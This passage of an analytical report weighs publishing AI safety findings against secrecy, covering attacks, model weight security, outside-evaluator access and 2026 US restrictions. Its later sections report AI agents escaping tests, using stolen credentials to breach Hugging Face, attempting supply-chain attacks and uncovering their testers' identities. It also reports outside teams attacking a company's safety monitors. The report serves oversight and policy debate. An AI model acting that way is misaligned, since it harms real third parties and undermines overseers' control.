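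Nobody can remove the part of such a technique that helps a rival, because the same technique makes a model both safer and more capable. The third premise is therefore very strong for alignment research, but the second, that the findings are hazardous, is fairly weak. The rival's model becomes somewhat more capable, but probably also somewhat safer, and other countries benefit from the added safety. A government that cares mainly about its lead over a rival may still object. Some safety research doesn't make models more capable. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from their smaller model, its score on a test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%.

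Some safety findings directly help attackers, including ways of getting round a model's safeguards and details of the systems that detect misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so they could study it. The researchers also had a detector for Grover's articles. When they used it to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

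### When publishing protects more than it harms

Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether a hazardous finding is still worth publishing by comparing what attackers and defenders would gain from it. Attackers gain less if they would get the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from one another, or if they could not use it. A paper that contains everything needed for an attack is more dangerous than one that is useless without a laboratory and years of experience. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded intelligence agency may be above that zone, and a lone amateur below it.

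The value of publishing to defenders depends on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution is possible and how hard it would be to spread. The Goldilocks zone applies to defenders too, since publication helps most when they could use a finding but would not have discovered it themselves. A small institute that could run a good test but not invent one gains more from a published method than the British institute does. Countries with the least to offer in a private exchange therefore benefit most from open publication.

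Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research worsens security in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than in computer security. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. But the comparison covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

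Defenders of openness object that warnings about publication often ignore what attackers can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term "marginal risk" for the additional danger of misuse that open-weight models create beyond closed models and existing technology, such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed this additional danger. Their proposed analysis, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps, can be adapted to findings:

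1. Specify the threat.
2. Establish how great the risk is already.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show how much risk the release would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An institute's case for withholding a test task because it mentions a dangerous virus would fail at the framework's fourth step if a textbook contained the same facts. The framework is a useful check on excessive secrecy, but the conclusion about missing evidence dates from February 2024, when no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises that Mythos Preview mostly passed in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues expected the marginal risk to change as models and defences developed.

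Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They would instead have researchers ask what rule they want the whole field to follow. Suppose an attack has ten difficult steps, and ten groups each publish the solution to a different one. Each group could truthfully say that its paper added little, but the ten papers together would explain how to carry out the attack.

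The better comparison depends on whether the information is already public. Publishing a fact that is already in textbooks adds almost no risk. If the fact is unpublished but other groups will probably publish it, they may be waiting on one another, and a common rule could change what all of them do.

Withholding information can also cause harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that people with a stake in a model could use "responsible" release as a pretext to suppress evidence of its risks. McCaslin and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to heart risks. An AI developer can call a finding an information hazard when it is mainly embarrassing, and outsiders can't challenge that label without seeing the evidence.

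### If ten groups hold the same finding

Even if every group honestly weighs the risks of publishing, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take an action that affects the others. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best.

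Suppose ten institutes hold a finding that would do more harm than good if published. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and any institute that judges it safe publishes it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With three institutes it would be 27%, and with twenty, 88%. This gives governments a reason to keep the group that receives a dangerous finding small, even if they trust every member.

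The calculation assumes that the institutes err independently, which is unlikely. Their staff read the same papers, consult many of the same experts and may ask the same AI models for advice. If all ten relied on a single assessment, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of release would be 10%. If they relied on a shared assessment half the time and judged independently the rest of the time, the chance would be about 38%.

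One group's decision to withhold its work can also provoke another group to publish. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University then made and published their own version, partly to show that holding back was futile.

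Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage agents from acting alone. For example, the ten institutes could publish only if at least six judged it safe. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly releasing the finding would be about 1 in 7,000. If they all relied on the same assessment, the chance would still be 10% after a vote. Shared mistakes make it less likely that one institute will publish when the others would not, but they also make consultation much less useful. A network of institutes would make better decisions if its members assessed the finding separately before comparing notes.

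Giving every member a veto would block too many useful findings. If a finding would help defenders, and each of the ten institutes has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block publication. A veto that suits pathogen research would therefore be a bad rule for ordinary software flaws, where delay often helps attackers.

### The attack on HAWK

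Anthropic faced a publication decision of this kind in 2026 involving HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Such schemes check that a message is authentic. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a standards process run by NIST, the American standards agency, and no production system used it.

HAWK relied on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in disguised form, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown how an extra symmetry in the grid would let an attacker work in roughly half as many dimensions, but they had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK. Mythos Preview found one, and it developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised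 it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that breaking HAWK-512 reduces to repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a 257-dimensional lattice. HAWK-512 was the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use. The attack cut the estimated work from about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. For HAWK-256, a weaker version that the designers had offered as a target, the work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program could recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on one large server.

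Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the paper to American government and industry partners. It mentioned no other government in its announcement. On July 28 it published the paper and a working program that accepts only HAWK-256 keys. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the key size, would have made it too inefficient to compete.

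Publication was clearly right by Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. Attackers had nothing to break into, and the defenders had a complete solution that had no downside for users. The knowledge was also unlikely to stay secret. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a cryptographer's blog post from the next day, says the attack mostly combined well-known tools. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, knew of three or four earlier attacks that had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, though the university doesn't say whether that person had seen Anthropic's paper.

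Publishing the HAWK program also made the result easy to check because, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, anyone could run it and see whether it recovered keys. Anthropic's improved attack on weakened AES, by contrast, was too large to run in full, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If Anthropic had kept the HAWK program private, other cryptographers would have had to do more of this slow checking themselves.

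The decision would have been much harder if banks or browsers had already been using HAWK and the attack had been practical. Anthropic asks what researchers should do when a model breaks a system in use, but does not answer. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a comparable dilemma from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Replacing a signature scheme across the world's software and devices would probably be quicker than changing locks, but much slower than an ordinary update.

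Researchers could announce that a deployed scheme was broken and withhold the method until users had moved to another one. But Ducas remarked that the final step is often easier "because you know where you want to go". An announcement that HAWK had a usable symmetry would have shown a skilled attacker where to look, and a capable model could then have searched for the rest. As such models become cheaper and easier to obtain, withholding the method will protect defenders for less time, and announcing the result alone will become more dangerous.

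## Model weights, company secrets and access for outside researchers

Researchers can study a closed model without a copy of it. The developer can let them query it, read its reasoning or examine its internals on the company's own machines, and can end their access at any time. The argument's third premise, that nobody can remove the hazard without losing what colleagues need, is therefore weaker for models than for some findings about them. But outsiders need the company's permission, and companies have both commercial and safety reasons to refuse.

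### What a thief gets

A leaked finding usually helps an attacker with one task, and it may lose its value once someone fixes the flaw it describes. A stolen copy of the weights lets the thief use all of the model's capabilities for as long as the thief has computers to run it. The developer can't recall the copy or see what the thief does with it.

The thief also escapes the model's safeguards. Filters that screen questions and answers typically run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken that training by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on their own examples.

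Weights are still easier to guard than knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compares them with the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A company can keep its weights in one place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and what its staff remember. A visitor could pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Letting outside researchers into the building can therefore harm a company even if they never have access to the weights.

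### RAND's five security levels

In an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Skilled individuals looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

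The report also identified 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. At level 5, the defender has to assume that the attacker's expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. The first version of a detailed standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. An essay for the think tank IFP, by the same team that wrote the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach level 5, which implies that American developers were not there yet.

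Developers don't publicly state their security level, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, so it is hard to say more about where they stand in 2026. The speaker also says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. *Lab Behavior & Industry* scores 16 companies on how well they kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%. These scores are getting old, and low ones may partly reflect companies' sensible reluctance to describe their defences.

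If developers can't yet stop a determined state from stealing model weights, sending copies to friendly institutes would be a bad way to coordinate. Each copy would be another target, and the weights would be only as secure as the least secure institute holding them.

### What different kinds of research need

Most safety research doesn't need a copy of the weights, but some of it needs more than a customer gets:

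| Access | What researchers can study | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Dangerous abilities; ways round the safeguards | Little more than with a paying customer, unless a way round the safeguards leaks |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it planned to deceive, cheated or suspected a test | A competitor could train its own model on the reasoning |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | What the model can do once someone has trained its refusals away | A version without safeguards exists, but the developer can delete it |
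| Internals | How the model represents ideas and reaches its answers | Researchers may learn how the company designs its models |

Developers already provide the first kind of access before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models from GPT-4 onward for abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work. Access to reasoning is more sensitive, but several developers have granted it to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

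Researchers can't answer some questions from a model's weights alone. To find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, they need the training data, the records of what the developer changed, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A thief with the finished weights would have most of what an attacker wants, but none of this material. A developer can therefore sometimes help safety researchers by sharing its records while keeping the model secure.

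### Three ways to open a closed model

Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer and the outside researchers agree on what the researchers may do, and the developer gives them accounts with those permissions. The researchers send their tests and receive the model's answers, along with its reasoning if the agreement covers it. The developer can log every request and close the accounts.

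METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from an exercise of this kind. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, which gave the developers an outside assessment of models that the public could not use. METR then published a joint report with its conclusions and only the private facts that the developers had approved for disclosure.

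The developer can usually see the test questions too. This is awkward for a government whose test of biological knowledge contains hazardous information, particularly if the developer is foreign.

On-site testing goes further by putting outsiders to work inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will send a team of six for four months. The team will check whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in the company's own use of the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

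Apollo starts with the records. OpenAI promised it access to unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, as well as conversations with the staff responsible. Apollo can then run its own experiments with OpenAI's tools and computers, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour, including any that the company's monitors may have missed, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The assessors can learn things from such access that no set of questions would reveal. OpenAI learns about its own mistakes and probably a good deal about the assessors' methods.

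This is still less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits the company for choosing credible partners and for doing this voluntarily.

On-site work protects the weights well but exposes know-how, for the reason RAND gives. A company may accept that risk with six people it has vetted and bound by contract, but it is much less likely to do so with staff from a rival government or from twenty friendly governments.

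A secure enclave could reduce both risks. It is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A remote evaluation would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may report, such as one score for each subject.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded. Each side checks the statement before sending anything.
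3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers, reports the agreed scores and deletes everything else.

Both sides learn the scores, but the evaluator never holds the weights and the developer never sees the questions. In principle, even two countries that distrust each other could run such a test if both trust the chip's maker.

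Enclaves make elicitation harder, because an evaluator who receives only a score can't see that a model declined a task, as Mythos Preview first did with AES, and can't prompt it to try again. The two sides could agree to release the model's answers too, but the evaluator would then learn more about the model, and hazardous answers would leave the enclave. Enclaves therefore suit tests that already work well, because researchers still developing a test need to see what the model does.

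### How the UK institute tightened its own tests

An institute with generous access has to protect the material it receives and contain the models it tests. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with some safety filters off and access to the open internet, to see what an attacker could do with them. According to the legal news service Out-Law's summary of the technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In October AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on.

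The institute ended the tests and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. On October 1 it announced that it could resume most of its work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes, made with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and the systems they run on. It described these changes as the first phase and said more work remained.

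These changes may affect the results. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a model tested with less access may look weaker than it is. Foreign colleagues comparing scores from before and after the changes will need to know which rules applied to each. The institute can share those rules safely, because it can describe the internet controls without describing the attacks.

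Besides escaping, an agent may uncover sensitive information about the organisation testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it, had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent did this despite the institute's initial countermeasures. It might also have found a developer's confidential records or another government's test questions if they had been within reach.

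A developer or an allied government has reason to look at such incidents before it trusts an institute with anything sensitive, but a partner that has never reported a problem may not be looking for one. The institute found the August incident itself, disclosed it and published its repairs so that others could use them.

### Open-weight models as a research commons

Open-weight models are the main counterexample to the idea that models are too dangerous to share, and the closest thing AI safety has to the shared archive in climate science. Anyone can download one, so a researcher in a country with no AI company can fine-tune it or study its internals without asking permission. A second group can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model, which it can't do with a closed model once the developer has changed or withdrawn it.

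Researchers use open-weight models to test safeguards that a developer would hesitate to let outsiders break. In October 2026, for example, AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data to make the models safer. The filtering was effective and affected little else, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

The best open models trail the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models overall, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

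A few months matter when abilities change this fast. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the British institute's simulated network attack, so researchers limited to open models could not have studied that ability when governments first had to respond to it. The gap between open models and those companies use internally is wider still, because these figures are measured from the date a closed model was released.

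Methods are the findings most likely to carry over from open models to closed ones. A scoring procedure, a tool for reading long logs or a technique for finding concepts inside a model can work on many systems, though someone has to check it on each. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. Evidence that a safeguard fails also carries over better than evidence that it works. If a weak model's safeguard fails against a simple attack, developers of stronger models should worry about theirs. If it holds, that is little evidence that it would hold in a model that is better at getting round obstacles.

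Measurements of one model's behaviour don't reliably apply to other models. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Since the rate differs even between OpenAI's own models, a Chinese open-weight model is a poor guide to how often GPT-6 Astra would attempt such attacks. A map of one model's internals also won't show where another model stores the same idea. Developers often release weights without the training data or checkpoints, so outsiders usually can't investigate whether training encouraged an open model to deceive, as Apollo is doing with OpenAI's models.

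Criminals can also download open model weights, and nobody can take them back. But the short gap between closed and open models weakens the case for keeping findings about closed models secret for long. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack in April, an open one may well be able to do so by autumn, with no filters and no company monitoring its use. Defenders need those months to prepare, and they can't do so unless someone tells them about the attack.

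### Company secrets and the OpenAI dismissals

Companies can label trade secrets, hazards and embarrassing records "confidential", but each needs different treatment. Outsiders can examine a trade secret, such as the recipe for a cheaper training run, under a non-disclosure agreement. A company can wait to disclose a hazard, such as a gap in its monitoring, until it has closed the gap, but embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold a record.

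METR's work on OpenAI's monitors shows how time can remove the hazard. In a three-week pilot that ended in August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the company's internal monitoring system. METR then reported weaknesses in the past version it had examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones that affected the current system, but METR had not checked this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

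A dispute that autumn centred on the line between secrecy and safety. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

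OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly say what the information was or what the researchers had done with it.

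The researchers say that dealing with outside safety organisations was part of their work. Korbak said he was told that OpenAI had fired him for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable enough to monitor. In their letter, the researchers say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made other staff less willing to disagree openly.

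According to EconoTimes, the Wall Street Journal later reported, on October 22, that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on Signal, which OpenAI considered an unapproved app. Disappearing messages would make it harder for a company to check what its staff had shared. But OpenAI said Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and its public statement had not mentioned the app.

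Without seeing the material, an outsider can't tell whether it was hazardous, commercially valuable or embarrassing. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't explain without repeating the leak. The researchers may equally have shared only what METR needed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Staff at other companies may decide that it is safer to tell evaluators less, even when the information would harm nobody.

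Apollo's terms from November offer a partial remedy. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers would then know where information is missing, but not whether it was withheld because it was hazardous or for business reasons.

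These terms depend on the company's consent, and so does most government access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's institute cannot legally force developers to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Even a willing company may need its own government's approval, as the American order suspending foreign access to Mythos 5 showed.

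## What changes when governments treat AI safety findings as national security

A government that treats AI safety findings as national security may withhold them to prevent misuse or to stay ahead of other states. In 2026 the American government had both aims, and several of its restrictions went further than preventing misuse required. Its testing centre stopped publishing assessments of leading models, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the White House asked developers to keep new models from Britain's testers. The government later eased or reversed the restrictions on models. The argument's fourth premise, that states will not share sensitive findings or models even with allies, is therefore too strong, but an ally can't rely on access that another government can withdraw.

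### Two reasons to keep a finding secret

Misuse secrecy keeps a finding from anyone who might do harm with it, whatever their nationality, while advantage secrecy keeps it from other states to preserve a lead over them. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers both, since losing a lead harms the country that loses it. But other governments have a reason to help only with misuse secrecy. Britain, for example, would gladly help the United States hide a recipe for a pathogen but has no reason to help it keep a lead over Britain.

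Suppose an American institute finds that a new AI model can take control of a common type of power-station computer. If the institute is worried about misuse, it can tell an allied agency that needs the details and will keep them secure, though it will still want few recipients because any of them might leak. An allied agency with strong security may even be a safer recipient than an American utility with weak security. If the institute wants to preserve a national advantage, it will put the utility ahead of the allied agency because the utility is American.

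If the institute also works out how to block the attack and wants to prevent misuse, it should tell everyone who operates such computers, including those in rival countries, because criminals will look for the stations that remain unprotected. But a government seeking an advantage may prefer its rival's stations to stay vulnerable, particularly if its own hackers might want to get into them. Some defensive findings are unsafe to spread whether the aim is to prevent misuse or to gain an advantage, because a tool that detects attacks can also help attackers avoid detection. The detector for the fake-news model Grover is an example.

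If a foreign researcher publishes an attack that an institute has kept secret, continued secrecy does little to prevent misuse, though an official statement might draw more attention to the attack. An institute seeking an advantage could still withhold its own report, because the report would show rivals how good its tests are and how long it had known about the attack.

Most decisions serve both aims to some degree, so who gets access is better evidence of a government's priorities than the reasons its officials give.

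### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives both aims in one sentence, which describes a cybersecurity effort that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance". The order created a voluntary process for testing models before release:

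1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA both spies on foreign networks and helps to defend American ones.
3. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
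4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention allied governments, and it rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

Other parts of the order favour sharing. Agencies were to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. They were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These measures are for American organisations, but foreigners use much of the same software and benefit when its makers fix it.

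The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, compares the order's approach with existing controls on dual-use technologies such as lasers and sensors. It identifies several gaps. The order does not define a covered frontier model, developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Gathering details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could also attract attackers.

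The briefing also describes an apparent shift in American policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack. This matters for how much research is kept secret. The classified benchmark covers hacking, where detailed results can be dangerous. A finding that a model deceives its users is much less useful to an attacker, so the case for classifying hacking tests doesn't apply to it.

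### The end of American public reports

About a week after the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal. The centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute.

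The government also said little about the new testing process. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use to test models or when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework despite that agreement.

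In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. It had still not resumed by November 8, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

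Some critics fear that this arrangement could lead officials to change or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It may need both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But more influence and money would not help outside researchers if the results stayed private.

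### Barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The models are technically similar, but Fable 5 was for the public and had additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 was only for trusted partners. Three days later, the American government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls this the first export control to target specific AI models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

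The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the government seemed to believe someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

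Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Before the launch, the American government, the British institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company had a commercial reason to play down the flaw, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's evidence, which Anthropic had received only verbally.

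On June 26, two weeks after the letter, the government began to relax the order by allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026) attributes the phrase "trusted partners" to the Commerce Department's letter. The remaining restrictions ended on June 30. The model attempted its attack on real people during the British institute's testing in July, so the order did not keep allied testers away for long.

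### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1, for approved partners only. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give the model to the British institute for testing, although similar American organisations received it. The institute had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The decision led to fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

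Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

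In the remarks Politico published, the American official talked about the nationality of the companies and the order in which countries would secure their systems. The White House could instead have given a reason based on misuse. The British institute was still tightening its controls after the incident it disclosed in August, and an American official could fairly have asked to see the new controls before sending another model.

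On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its access to models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, adds that Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. Narayan was very confident that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

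The AI Security Institute has tested newer American models since then. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network. The designers had planted weaknesses in earlier networks, but the models had to find their own way into this one. The institute ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The abstract doesn't give the dates of the tests, so the results alone don't show that access before release had resumed.

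### The case for securing American systems first

The official's reason deserves consideration. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them is most dangerous in its first weeks, and a government is responsible for its own hospitals and power stations before anyone else's. Limiting copies and users during those weeks also reduces the chance of a leak. If the delay really lasted no more than 30 days, an ally might accept it in return for reliable access afterwards.

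But the request concerned testing, and a British evaluation would not slow American repairs. Both countries could test the model at the same time, as they apparently did with Fable 5 before its launch. The British institute might also find a dangerous ability that American testers had missed, which both governments would want to know about before release. Making the British institute wait protects American systems only if the institute is likely to leak the model or let it escape, and officials did not publicly argue that it was.

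A second objection is that nobody outside the government can check the NSA's standard. Some of the benchmark has to stay secret, but the threshold itself is much less sensitive. If the NSA has set the threshold too high, dangerous models will reach the public without review, and if it has set it too low, officials could delay harmless ones. The order does not provide for an independent reviewer with security clearance, who could check for both errors and publish a short conclusion.

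The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the criteria should be requirements such as secure computers, vetted staff and a genuine defensive need, and a Dutch or Japanese agency could work to meet them. Without published criteria, a foreign government can't tell whether it failed a security test or was excluded because of its nationality. The selection of more than 100 American institutions in June suggests that nationality mattered a great deal.

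### What the public loses

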